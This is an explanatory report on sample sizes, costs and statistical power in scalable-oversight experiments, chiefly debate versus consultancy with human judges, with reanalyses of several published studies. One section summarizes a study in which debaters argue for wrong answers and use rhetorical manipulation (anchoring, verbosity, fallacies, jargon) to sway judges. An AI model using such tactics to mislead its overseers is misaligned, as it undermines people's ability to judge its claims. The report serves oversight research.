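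Hard tasks can leave even a large trial with few successes to compare. In a randomized trial outside oversight research, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through a series of biology tasks. One group could use the internet, and the other could use AI models as well. The team had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence of three tasks. Only five people (6.6%) in the internet group and four (5.2%) in the AI group did.

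The main comparison rested on only nine successes, so AI access might have cut the completion rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half (the 95% interval for the ratio is 0.24 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues estimate that, at the completion rate they observed without AI, their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants attended 37 four-hour sessions on average, for a total of roughly 22,600 hours. The published pay details don't include an hourly rate, but at an assumed $20 an hour, wages alone would have come to about $450,000.

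The team got some information from how far participants progressed. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A statistical model gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI access helped people progress further. The researchers treat this as exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than a clear result on the planned outcome would have been, but recording the steps required no additional participants.

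Oversight researchers can do something similar by asking judges how confident they are. If one judge moves from 50% to 70% confidence in the correct answer and another moves from 50% to 95%, both count as correct, but debate helped the second more. Recording confidence, as the New York team did, therefore gives researchers more information from each paid judgment when accuracy is near the ceiling. It doesn't help with questions where the arguments leave judges exactly as uncertain as before.

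### When models know more than the experts

Sandwiching requires AI models to perform worse than the experts, so a set of hard questions that researchers pay for may be usable for only a few years before models catch up. On GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, *Cost-of-Pass* measured an accuracy of 73.8% for o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024. Experts scored 65% on the whole set, but they should do better on the subset, because it contains questions that the checkers had found answerable. This means o1 had not necessarily overtaken them, but it was in their range about a year after GPQA came out. In biology, Hong and colleagues describe leading models as outperforming experts on tests of knowledge, laboratory planning and troubleshooting.

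Old questions remain usable for some purposes after a model outscores individual experts. The answer key may still be right if several specialists agreed on it after careful work, and researchers can still tell a debater to argue for a false answer, however capable it is. But an expert's score can no longer serve as the upper point of comparison, and one expert cannot easily check new claims made in a debate, including true ones the expert has not seen before.

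Writing harder questions restores the gap for a while. For the research part of *FrontierScience* (2026), 45 scientists wrote problems that should each take at least three to five hours to solve. At an assumed $100 an hour, two independent attempts at one problem would cost $600 to $1,000, compared with $117 for the two expert checks in the GPQA estimate. In its advertisement, Outlier also asks physicists for problems that current models cannot solve, and offers up to $318 for a problem with its solution. At Outlier's maximum hourly rate of $50, $318 would pay for a little over six hours of work. The actual fee depends on quality and time spent, and the problem may become too easy as soon as a stronger model appears.

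### Hiding the text from the judge

A cheaper alternative is to create the knowledge gap by withholding a document, as the New York study did with its short stories. At the reading speed and wage assumed earlier, a researcher could make a participant an expert on one story for less than $7, whereas a physicist takes years to train and costs $50 or more an hour.

Checking answers also becomes cheap. An ordinary reader could read a story and answer ten questions about it in an estimated 40 minutes. At $20 an hour, five independent checks would cost about $7 per question. QuALITY, the set that supplied the New York questions, had three to five such readers per question. It also recorded which wrong answer these readers found most tempting, and the New York team used that answer as the false option in its debates. The team kept only questions that readers had marked as needing more than a sentence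 or two of context, so a single quotation was unlikely to settle a debate.

Because the stories are fiction, judges almost never knew the answer in advance. Michael and colleagues report that judges began with a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. A researcher can therefore assume that accuracy without help is close to 50% and spend little or nothing on a separate condition to measure it. Dropping that condition from a study with three equal conditions frees a third of the judgments. The method will also keep working as debaters become more capable, as long as the judges are people who haven't read the story. A model judge may have seen it in training, since the stories are in the public domain.

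The objection is that lacking information differs from lacking skill. A judge who lacks a passage can understand it once a debater quotes it. In the Pashkov debate, the judge needed no training to see what the passage about the invoice in the stolen car implied. But a judge without a chemistry degree may have the full reaction mechanism on the screen and still be unable to tell whether it works. People overseeing future AI systems will probably lack skill more often than information, so a protocol that succeeds on hidden text could fail where oversight is most needed.

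Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) point out in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that earlier debate experiments mostly simulated a gap in ability with a gap in information. When the text is hidden from judges, a judge who gets no help also sees less of the evidence than one who does, so doing better than the unaided judge proves little. Consultancy also gives the judge quotations, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues consider it a weak comparison because half of those judges hear only the case for the wrong answer.

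The paper's own measure compares how much a judge believes an adviser arguing for the truth with how much the judge believes one arguing for a falsehood. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to the truth in the first case and 0.6 to the falsehood in the second, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. A higher score means that the protocol gives an AI system more reason to be honest. This measure allows a fairer comparison with a judge who gets no help, but an experiment that withholds a document from the judge still tests a lack of information rather than a lack of skill.

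To get closer to a difference in ability, they gave a calculator to the debaters but not to the judge, and let both see each full problem. The 100 problems came from a set of grade-school mathematics questions, and the judge was a small language model. With human judges, the same design would probably produce a ceiling effect, because most adults can solve such problems unaided. Creating a comparable gap between people would require harder mathematics, and therefore paying experts, which researchers can avoid by hiding text from the judge instead.

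Michael and colleagues' comparison is still useful despite these objections, because both protocols had the same limits on quotation per round. A researcher can spend part of the budget testing separately whether debate's advantage carries over to judges who lack skill. Splitting the $10,000 equally would buy 1,000 hidden-text judgments at $5 and 200 judgments on specialist questions at $25, with minimum detectable differences of 7.7 and 17.1 points respectively. A ten-point advantage would probably show up with the hidden texts but could easily be missed with the specialist questions, and a researcher might then wrongly conclude that debate helps judges who lack information but not judges who lack skill.

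## How many judgments, judges and questions a result needs

The standard calculation of how many judgments to buy starts from the simplest case, in which every judgment comes from a different judge on a different question. Real experiments reuse judges and questions, and each kind of reuse raises the number of judgments needed.

### Comparing two accuracies

If a share p of judgments is right, the variance of a single judgment is p(1 − p). Variance is the square of the standard error, and for an average of n judgments it falls to p(1 − p)/n. When two protocols have n judgments each, their variances add up, so the standard error of the difference between them is:

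SE = √{[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n}

At the 5% level, the measured difference is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The measured difference also varies by chance around the true one, and in one study out of five it falls short by more than 0.84 standard errors. To have 80% power, a study therefore needs a true difference of at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Squaring 2.80 gives 7.84, and solving for n gives:

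n per protocol = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

In the New York study, accuracy was 74% for consultancy and 84% for debate between people. The variances are 0.1924 and 0.1344, which sum to 0.3268. Dividing that sum by 0.10² and multiplying by 7.84 gives 257 judgments per protocol after rounding up, or 514 in total.

If debate raised accuracy only to 79%, each protocol would need 1,124 judgments by the same calculation. At $5 per judgment, the total cost would rise from $2,570 to $11,240. At $50, which is within the range estimated earlier for a debate between people, it would rise from $25,700 to $112,400. Halving the difference in accuracy roughly quadruples the cost because the formula divides by the square of that difference. The factor here is 4.4 because single judgments vary most at 50% accuracy, and 79% is closer to 50% than 84% is. Detecting an improvement from 74%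 to 76% would take 7,347 judgments per protocol.

The formula is a good approximation. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), a study of flattery in AI answers, used statistical software to plan a comparison of 50% with 57%. The software gave 796 observations per condition, and the formula gives 793. For 90% power, a researcher replaces the 7.84 in the formula with 10.5. In the ten-point example, this raises the number of judgments from 257 to 344 per protocol and adds $870 to the total cost at $5 per judgment.

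### From a budget to a detectable difference

Researchers often have a fixed budget and need to know what it can show. If B is the money left after one-off costs and c is the price of a usable judgment, a comparison of two protocols gets B/(2c) judgments for each. Turning the formula round gives the minimum detectable difference:

D = 2.8 × √(2cV / B)

V is the sum of the two variances. The researcher has to guess it in advance, but the guess has little effect on D. V is 0.375 if both accuracies are near 75% and 0.5 if both are near 50%, and D is about 15% larger in the second case.

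Suppose a team has $6,000 and spends $1,000 preparing questions. With accuracies near 75% and the $6.88 estimated earlier for an online judgment of a prepared debate, the remaining $5,000 gives a minimum detectable difference (D) of 9.0 points. Halving that to 4.5 points would take $20,000 for judgments. If the team kept the $5,000 but compared four protocols, each pair of protocols would get half the money, and D would rise to 12.7 points.

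A study can still detect smaller differences some of the time. In the two-protocol study, which costs $5,000, a true difference of 6.3 points would produce a significant result half of the time, since 6.3 points is 1.96 standard errors.

### Several judgments from one judge

These numbers are too low for a study in which each judge makes several judgments. Some judges read more carefully than others, so a judge who got the last question right is more likely than average to get the next one right. A second judgment from the same judge therefore adds less information than a judgment from a new one.

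The correlation r between two judgments by the same judge measures this likeness. It is 0 if all judges are equally good and 1 if each judge gets either everything right or everything wrong. At an average accuracy of 75%, even an r of 0.1 means that the judges' true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 14 points, so many lie between 61% and 89%.

With m judgments per judge, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent judgments by a factor called the **design effect**:

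design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

In the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, the 1 is the variance of the judgments themselves, and (m − 1)r comes from each judgment's correlation with the m − 1 others by the same judge. With ten judgments per judge and an r of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so each protocol needs 489 judgments instead of 257. However many questions one judge answers, the answers never count for more than 1/r independent judgments, here ten.

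In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, judges averaged about 13 sessions each. If r were 0.1, the design effect would be 2.2, and the study's 896 sessions would measure the judges' overall accuracy about as precisely as 400 independent sessions.

Simulations based on real ratings have found corrections of a similar size. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. They simulated two AI models, one that matched the human raters and one that gave random responses 30% of the time, and calculated how many ratings a researcher would need to tell them apart. Finding a significant difference in accuracy took 500 ratings when they ignored the fact that the same people had rated a whole batch, and 2,500 when they accounted for it.

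### How many judgments to buy from each judge

Taking only one judgment per judge avoids the problem but may be expensive, because the researcher pays to recruit, screen and train a judge who then answers a single question. The cheapest compromise is:

m = √[(cost of adding a judge / cost of a judgment) × (1 − r)/r]

This value of m minimizes the total cost for a given precision. If a new judge costs $60 before giving any judgments, each judgment costs $5 and r is 0.1, m is √(12 × 9), or about 10. The table shows what it would cost to detect the difference between 74% and 84%, with half the judges under each protocol.

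| Judgments per judge | Price per judgment, with recruitment | Judges | Judgments | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $65.00 | 514 | 514 | $33,410 |
| 5 | $17.00 | 144 | 720 | $12,240 |
| 10 | $11.00 | 98 | 980 | $10,780 |
| 20 | $8.00 | 76 | 1,520 | $12,160 |
| 50 | $6.20 | 62 | 3,100 | $19,220 |

The price per judgment falls with each row of the table, but the total cost rises beyond ten judgments per judge. A team that chose 50 because each judgment costs only $6.20 would pay 78% more than it needed to. Choosing half or twice the best number of judgments per judge adds only about 13% to the total, which helps because researchers rarely know r in advance. The best number would be 24 if r were 0.02 and 5 if r were 0.3.

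The ratio of the two costs varies widely between studies. Using the $29 per qualified judge and $3.91 per session worked out earlier for Rahman and colleagues, the formula gives about 8 sessions per judge, not far from the 13 they collected. Liu and colleagues recruited on Prolific, where a new judge cost almost nothing beyond pay for the time spent on instructions and practice. If the debate again counts for 8 of the 15 paid minutes, the best number for their study would have been about 3 judgments per judge, and collecting only one cost about 20% more than necessary. They may have accepted the extra cost to keep judges from tiring or learning to spot the manipulations.

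The calculation changes if each judge works under both protocols. A careful judge then raises the accuracy of debate and consultancy alike, and the judge's general skill cancels out when the researcher subtracts one from the other. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show that only differences in how much each participant benefits still add to the error. If s is the standard deviation of that benefit across judges and w is the random variation left within judges, added up over the two protocols, the cheapest number becomes:

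m = √[(cost of adding a judge / cost of a judgment) × 2w / s²]

With the same prices, accuracies near 75% and an r of 0.1, w is about 0.34. If the benefit of debate varies between judges by 10 points, the best number of judgments per judge rises from 10 to about 28, half of them under each protocol. If the benefit varies by 5 points, the best number is 57. At ten minutes each, 57 judgments would take more than nine hours, so in practice judges would run out of patience before reaching that number.

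### Questions are also a sample

Researchers use only a few of the questions they could have asked, just as they use only a few judges. They usually want to draw a conclusion about debate in general, but debate may help more on some questions than on others. For example, it may help more when the answer depends on a passage that a good debater can quote than when both sides have little evidence to use.

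If the benefit of debate averages 10 points and varies across questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, debate would do harm on about three questions in ten. With q questions, the standard error of the average benefit can't fall below 20/√q points, even with enough judges to measure the benefit on each question exactly. That minimum is 10 points with four questions and 2 points with 100.

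The table also includes sampling noise from the limited number of judgments. It assumes independent judges, accuracies of 74% and 84%, and questions that appear equally often under both protocols.

| Questions | Standard error, 257 judgments per protocol | Standard error, 1,028 judgments per protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.6 points | 10.2 points |
| 10 | 7.3 points | 6.6 points |
| 25 | 5.4 points | 4.4 points |
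| 100 | 4.1 points | 2.7 points |

At $5 per judgment, a researcher with four questions who quadruples the number of judgments spends another $7,710 and lowers the standard error by less than half a point. Using ten questions instead of four, with the original number of judgments, lowers it by more than three points.

Power therefore has a ceiling when the number of questions is fixed, which Judd and colleagues say surprises many researchers. In the example with four questions and a true average benefit of ten points, power can't exceed about 17%, however many judges take part. With 32 questions, the ceiling is 81%. Psychologists have often spent money on more participants when more items would have raised power further. Judd and colleagues cite a review of one field in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 "targets", the items that participants respond to.

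Ignoring variation between questions in the analysis is worse than low power. Suppose debate has no benefit on average but helps on some questions and harms on others, again with a standard deviation of 20 points. A researcher who has four questions and 257 judgments per protocol, and analyzes the judgments as if they were independent, would find a significant difference about half of the time instead of 5%. With 1,028 judgments per protocol, this would rise to 73%. The difference would be real for those four questions, but the larger sample would make the researcher more confident in a conclusion that may not hold for other questions. To avoid this, Judd and colleagues recommend a mixed model, a regression that estimates how much participants and targets vary and includes both in the error.

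Researchers who test AI models without human judges also have to decide how many questions to use. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as a sample from a larger population and gives a formula for how many questions a new test needs in order to detect a chosen difference between two models.

### More questions or more judgments on each

If new questions cost nothing, the researcher should use each one only once under each protocol. More judgments on the same question reduce only the ordinary noise, whereas judgments on new questions also reduce the error from the choice of questions. But questions often do cost money, and the best number of judgments per question under each protocol is then:

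h = √[V × cost of a question / (2 × cost of a judgment × s²)]

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the benefit across questions. If s is 20 points, h is about 6 for a $50 question with $5 judgments, and about 8 for the specialist questions priced earlier at $420, with $25 judgments. Expensive questions justify more reuse, but the square root keeps h fairly low.

Because of this variation, the earlier estimate that a $10,000 study with ten new specialist questions could detect a difference of 15.9 points was too optimistic. If debate's benefit varies across questions by 20 points, the minimum detectable difference becomes about 24 points. Ten questions with about 12 judgments each per protocol is already close to the best split of the budget, so $10,000 is too little for a study with new specialist questions.

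Several studies of human ratings also support rating more items over collecting more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated fixed labeling budgets and found that spreading labels over more items did better in all 15 budget settings, significantly so in 14. For a single item, the second additional label improved predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) summarizes work by Dorner and Hardt that reaches a similar conclusion for comparisons with two outcomes, under particular assumptions and with a large enough budget.

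Other recent work seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reliably separate two models. For every dataset they tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, but almost always with more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) present the method as a way to capture disagreement among people that a single "correct" label would hide.

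The disagreement comes mostly from what the ratings are for. In this second group of studies, the raters supply the standard. Whether a comment is offensive depends on how people react to it, so a researcher needs many reactions to the same comment to know what a model should reproduce. Most oversight experiments start with an answer key, so researchers can score a single judgment against it. They want to estimate average accuracy over many questions, which favors using more questions.

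Even among subjective ratings, the best split depends on the data and the measure. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, one rater per comment was best for measuring accuracy on the toxicity data. On 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated for safety, the same measure worked best with 40 raters per conversation and took 5,000 ratings in total. A researcher can't reuse another project's number of raters without checking that the two projects measure the same thing.

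Oversight experiments may still need several judgments per question. To find out which questions debate fails on, researchers have to measure accuracy separately for each question. When accuracy is near 75%, that takes about 75 judgments per question for an interval of ten percentage points either way. Estimating how much the benefit varies across questions also requires a few repeated judgments. With only one judgment per question under each protocol, researchers can't tell whether debate fails on a question or the judge was unlucky.

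When judges and questions both vary, their contributions to the error add up:

SE² = (variance of the benefit across judges / number of judges) + (variance across questions / number of questions) + (remaining noise / judgments per protocol)

An experiment with 50 judges costs $10,000 if each judge costs $60 to recruit and gives 28 judgments at $5 each. Each judge gives half of these judgments under each protocol, and the judges share a set of 100 existing questions. If the benefit varies by 10 points across judges and 20 across questions, the standard error is 3.3 points and the minimum detectable difference is 9.2. Treating the 1,400 judgments as independent would give a minimum detectable difference of 6.5 points, which is too low.

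A study can use more questions without giving each judge more work. Judd and colleagues suggest dividing the participants into groups and giving each group its own items. For example, if 30 participants can respond to 15 items each, three groups of ten can cover 45 items.

### Four manipulations, four stories

The detective study by Liu and colleagues had enough judges for its main question, too few for its secondary questions, and only four stories for all of them. It asked whether a debater can win judges over with rhetoric that adds no evidence. The researchers tested four kinds:

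- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps tying later arguments to facts presented at the start.
- **Verbosity:** the debater uses more words and supporting detail to make the same overall argument.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a recurring error in reasoning, such as a false dilemma.
- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or technical language to sound more credible.

For each of four stories, a language model wrote one ordinary debate between a side accusing the real culprit and a side accusing an innocent suspect. The researchers then had it rewrite one side's argument and rebuttal using one of four kinds of manipulation, with two versions for each combination of side and kind. This gave 16 manipulated debates and one ordinary debate per story, or 68 debates in total. Manipulating each side in turn separates the effect of the rhetoric from the effect of being right.

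Two features of the debates limit what the results show about debate as a protocol. First, the researchers showed each manipulated debate to six language models acting as judges, and kept it only if at least one model changed its verdict toward the manipulated side and none changed away from it. The study therefore tested only manipulations selected for their effect on models. Second, the opponent's speeches were unchanged from the ordinary debate, so the opponent could not reply to expose the manipulation. Irving and his colleagues' hope for debate depends on such replies, and a live opponent might have reduced the effect.

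Of the 369 judges, 297 read a manipulated debate and 72 an ordinary one. Among those who read a manipulated debate, 67% chose side A when it had the manipulated speeches and 50% chose it when side B had them. Liu and colleagues define the shift as half of that gap, which gives 8.6 points toward the manipulated side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002). Detecting a gap of 17 points with 80% power takes about 125 judges per group, so the study's groups of 148 and 149 were large enough for the pooled effect.

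Of the 72 judges who saw ordinary debates, 71% chose side A, slightly more than when side A had the manipulated speeches. Manipulation therefore seems to have helped side B but not side A. The regression behind the 8.6 points assumes that manipulation helps both sides equally, and it predicts that only 61% of judges would choose side A in ordinary debates. The standard error of the 71% is about 5 points, so the discrepancy could be chance, but it could also mean that the effect depends on which side uses manipulation.

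For the separate kinds of manipulation, the sample was much too small:

| Manipulation | Judges | Shift toward the manipulated side | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Verbosity | 72 | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |

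All four estimates are close to the pooled 8.6 points, but none is significant. Their standard errors are 5.5 to 5.8 points, so the minimum detectable difference for a single kind is 15 to 16 points. If the true effect of a kind were 8.6 points, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time.

To detect an effect of 8.6 points with 80% power, the standard error has to fall from 5.8 points to 8.6/2.8, or 3.1 points. That takes (5.8/3.1)², or about 3.6, times as many judgments, which is roughly 265 per kind instead of 74. If the number of ordinary debates grew in proportion, the study would need about 1,330 usable judgments. At $6.88 each, these would cost about $9,100 instead of $2,500. Testing four effects also makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance, so the researchers corrected their p-values. Under the strictest threshold in that correction,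 the study would need about 5 times as many judgments instead of 3.6.

Finding out which kind of manipulation works best would be harder still. The largest gap between two kinds, verbosity and fallacies, was 4 points, with a standard error of about 8 points. Detecting a gap of that size reliably would take around 30 times as many judgments. Liu and colleagues found no evidence that the four effects differ (p = 0.956) and rightly call this inconclusive, since a study of this size could have missed large differences. They could have used the same 297 judges to study one kind of manipulation precisely, but the result would have applied only to that kind.

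More judges would not make up for having only four stories. The analysis treats the 369 judgments as independent, with no term for story. This doesn't bias the pooled effect much, because every story had equal numbers of manipulations on both sides, so an easy story favors neither. But the 95% interval describes only what would happen with new judges and the same four stories. If the effect of manipulation varies across stories with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error rises from 2.9 to 5.8 points, and the interval for stories in general runs from about −3 to 20. Even with a standard deviation of 7 points, the interval would include zero. The study is therefore good evidence that manipulation shifted judgments about these stories, but weaker evidence that it would do so for others.

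The finding on speaking order is more fragile. Accuracy was 63% when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% otherwise, a gap with a p-value below 0.001. But the culprit's accuser spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, so the comparison is between two pairs of stories. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. Treating each story's accuracy as a single data point gives a p-value of about 0.13 (own calculation). Speaking first may well help, but the second pair of stories may also have been harder to solve. Reversing the order in half of the debates about each story would have separated the two explanations without requiring more judges.

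A similar problem affects a finding about how judges reasoned. Judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. But 34 of the 56 judges who relied on it had read the story about a stolen necklace, in which marks left in a carpet by high heels identify the thief. In that story, judges who used physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. In the story about a missing quarterback, they did slightly worse than the others, at 63% against 76%. Only three judges of the remaining two stories relied on physical evidence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that differences in difficulty limit this finding. It is evidence that physical clues help in the necklace story, but it provides little evidence about detective stories in general.

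About 30% of the judges of manipulated debates correctly named the manipulated side afterwards. These judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges (p = 0.014). This suggests that recognizing manipulation offers some protection, but the comparison is one of several exploratory ones, and judges who had already decided against a side may have been more likely to call it biased.

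With the same number of judges, the study could have supported a broader conclusion by using 32 stories instead of four. Two manipulated debates per story, one for each side, would still have made 64. If the effect varies by 10 points across stories, the standard error for stories in general would have been 3.4 points instead of 5.8. At the $50 per question assumed earlier, preparing the 28 extra stories would have cost $1,400. Spending that on about 200 more judges for the original four stories would have lowered the standard error only from 5.8 to 5.5.

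## How small samples have made conclusions fragile

A study with too few judgments will probably overstate any real effect it detects. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which 65% of all people prefer one of two dialogue systems. A study that asks 25 people has only about 30% power, because the result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72%) choose the same system. Every study that correctly detects the preference therefore overstates it, and the average share among those studies is 76% (own calculation). With 100 people, power is over 80%, and the significant studies overstate the preference by only one or two points on average.

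Andrew Gelman and John Carlin described two errors of this kind in 2014. In an **exaggeration error** (Type M, for magnitude), a significant estimate is larger than the true effect. In a **sign error** (Type S), a significant estimate points in the wrong direction, so a study might report that debate misleads judges when it helps them.

How often these errors occur depends on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error. The table assumes a standard error of 5 points, so an estimate is significant once it reaches 9.8 points in either direction.

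| True gap between protocols (own calculation) | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 5% | 12 points | 28% |
| 5 points | 17% | 12 points | 1% |
| 10 points | 52% | 14 points | almost none |
| 15 points | 85% | 16 points | almost none |

If the true gap is 5 points, an accurate estimate isn't significant, and any significant estimate is at least about double the true gap. The average over all such studies would still be right, but publishing or citing only the significant ones inflates it.

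Low power also makes a significant result less likely to be real. Suppose researchers test 100 protocols, of which 20 help and 80 make no difference. With 80% power, the studies produce 16 correct detections and 4 false alarms, so 80% of the significant results are real. With 17% power, they produce three or four correct detections and the same 4 false alarms, so fewer than half are real.

### Small samples in language research

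To find out how common low statistical power was in research on language technology, Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons from 41 papers presented in 2019 at EMNLP, a major conference in the field. In each comparison, people rated the output of a new system and of the best existing one. In 69% of the experiments, they rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three.

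The team then simulated experiments of this size, using several large sets of real ratings to estimate how much raters and items vary. With the variation found in most of those sets, 100 items and three raters gave adequate power only if the two systems differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even with less variable ratings, detecting a difference of 0.05 took ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items. Readers often couldn't check a particular experiment's power, because 34% of the experiments did not report the number of ratings per item and 28% did not report the number of raters.

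If researchers publish mainly significant results, small studies should report larger effects than big ones. Card and colleagues found a slight tendency in that direction, but it could easily be chance (p = 0.32). Their audit is therefore good evidence that experiments were too small, but not that selective publication had inflated the results.

A slightly later audit, by van der Lee and colleagues (2021), found similar problems. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, only 23% of the papers in that audit reported a statistical analysis of whether their results were significant, and only 13% stated their hypotheses. The median human evaluation covered 100 items. Both audits describe research from before modern chat assistants, and neither examined oversight experiments, which are few enough to review one by one.

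### Short debates that did not help

The first of these studies was large. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a correct and an incorrect answer to questions about stories from QuALITY, the dataset later used in the New York debates. The writers supported their arguments with short excerpts from the story. The 194 judges, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had 90 seconds to search the story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts, and some saw the arguments as well.

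Three workers judged each question in each condition. The released data contain arguments on 1,472 questions, which implies about 4,400 judgments per condition, or roughly 13,200 across all conditions (own calculation). Workers earned 15 cents per question and 40 cents more for a correct answer. At an accuracy of about 71%, they earned an average of 43 cents per judgment, or about $5,750 in total before platform fees. The 90-second limit made the judgments very cheap but made the task less like careful oversight.

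The excerpts helped, but adding arguments did not improve accuracy further. Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for each method they used to choose the wrong answer. In the largest group, about half of the questions, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. The estimated effect of adding arguments was −1.6 points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 1 if the judgments were independent, or about −5 to 2 with an assumed design effect of 2. A study of this size could miss a benefit of one or two points but would be unlikely to miss one of ten, so low power doesn't explain its null result.

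The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so they could not rebut them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes for each judgment. The researchers hired 32 judges through the freelancing website Upwork and kept the 16 who did best in a first trial. Judges could abstain, and the researchers later changed the bonuses to encourage more abstentions.

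Under the original bonuses, judges were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Under the new bonuses, accuracy was again two or three points lower with arguments than without, but judges also gave fewer wrong answers. None of these differences was significant. The paper gives neither the total number of judgments nor confidence intervals for the differences, so readers can only guess at the precision. One of its test statistics implies that the analysis covered 13 judges. If the measured effect of arguments varied across judges with a standard deviation of 10 points, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy from 74.8% to 72.2% would run from about −9 to 3 points. That would rule out a benefit of ten points but not one of two or three.

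### Large gains with four people per task

Bowman and colleagues had far fewer participants but got clearer results because the effect was much larger. Their participants could chat freely with an AI assistant, a simpler form of help than debate. One group answered specialized exam questions, and the other answered QuALITY questions with five minutes of access to the story. The researchers dropped the top scorer from each group, leaving four participants for each task, who answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it.

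With the assistant, average accuracy rose from 57% to 75% on the exam questions and from 49% to 77% on the stories. The results table has no error bars, but they can be estimated. The least favorable assumption about the questions is that all four participants always got the same ones right and wrong, so that their 400 answers carried only as much information as 100 independent ones. The standard error of each gain would then be about 6.6 points, which would still put the 18-point gain on the exam questions 2.8 standard errors from zero and the 28-point gain on the stories 4.3.

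The exclusions don't overturn the result either. The two excluded participants had scored 84% and 89% without help, while the others averaged 57% and 49%. If the assistant had made no difference to the excluded pair, including them would have reduced the gains by a fifth, to about 15 and 23 points. Bowman and colleagues list the exclusions as a limitation because they make it harder to notice when the assistant fails to help.

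Their comparison with the model working alone is less secure. Participants with the assistant beat the model's best score by about 10 points on each task, which is only about 2.3 standard errors under the same unfavorable assumption. It is somewhat reassuring that all eight participants scored above 71% with the assistant, while the model's best scores were 66% and 67%. But eight people hired through one company can't show how much non-experts in general would benefit.

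### The ten-point gap in New York

The result from Michael and colleagues most needs a close look because it was the first to show an advantage for debate over consultancy with human judges, and it only just reached significance. The accuracies of 84% in 154 debates between people and 74% in 96 consultancies with a human adviser correspond to 130 and 71 correct verdicts. If one of the correct debate verdicts had been wrong, p would have risen from 0.04 to 0.06 (own calculation).

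This p-value also assumes that the sessions were independent, which Michael and colleagues say was not strictly true. The same 19 people judged all the sessions, and some sessions shared a story or even a question. A design effect of 1.2 would raise p from 0.04 to about 0.06. If each judge gave eight judgments under each protocol, a correlation of only 0.03 between judgments by the same judge would produce a design effect that large. But some people judged both debates and consultancies, so differences in skill between judges partly cancel out, and the right correction could be smaller.

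An appendix to the paper partly addresses this by comparing the protocols again with a model that allows judges to differ in skill, both overall and under each protocol. The gap is still significant, but only barely (p = 0.0487). The model has no terms for questions or stories. Instead, the researchers compared the variation in verdicts within each story or question with the overall variation, and found little sign that sessions on the same material had similar outcomes. This check could easily miss a moderate similarity because there were only 1.45 debates per question on average, and it doesn't test whether debate has a larger advantage on some stories than on others.

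A p-value of 0.04 means that the ten-point gap was about two standard errors from zero, so the standard error was about 5 points. The true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 points. If it were 5 points, a study like this one would have about 17% power, and its significant estimates would average about 12 points. This calculation assumes a gap of 5 points instead of using the observed 10 because Card and colleagues warn against calculating a study's power from its own result. An exaggerated estimate would make the study look more powerful than it was. These calculations illustrate how much depends on small changes, but they don't show that the ten-point estimate is too high. A reanalysis would need data from the individual sessions.

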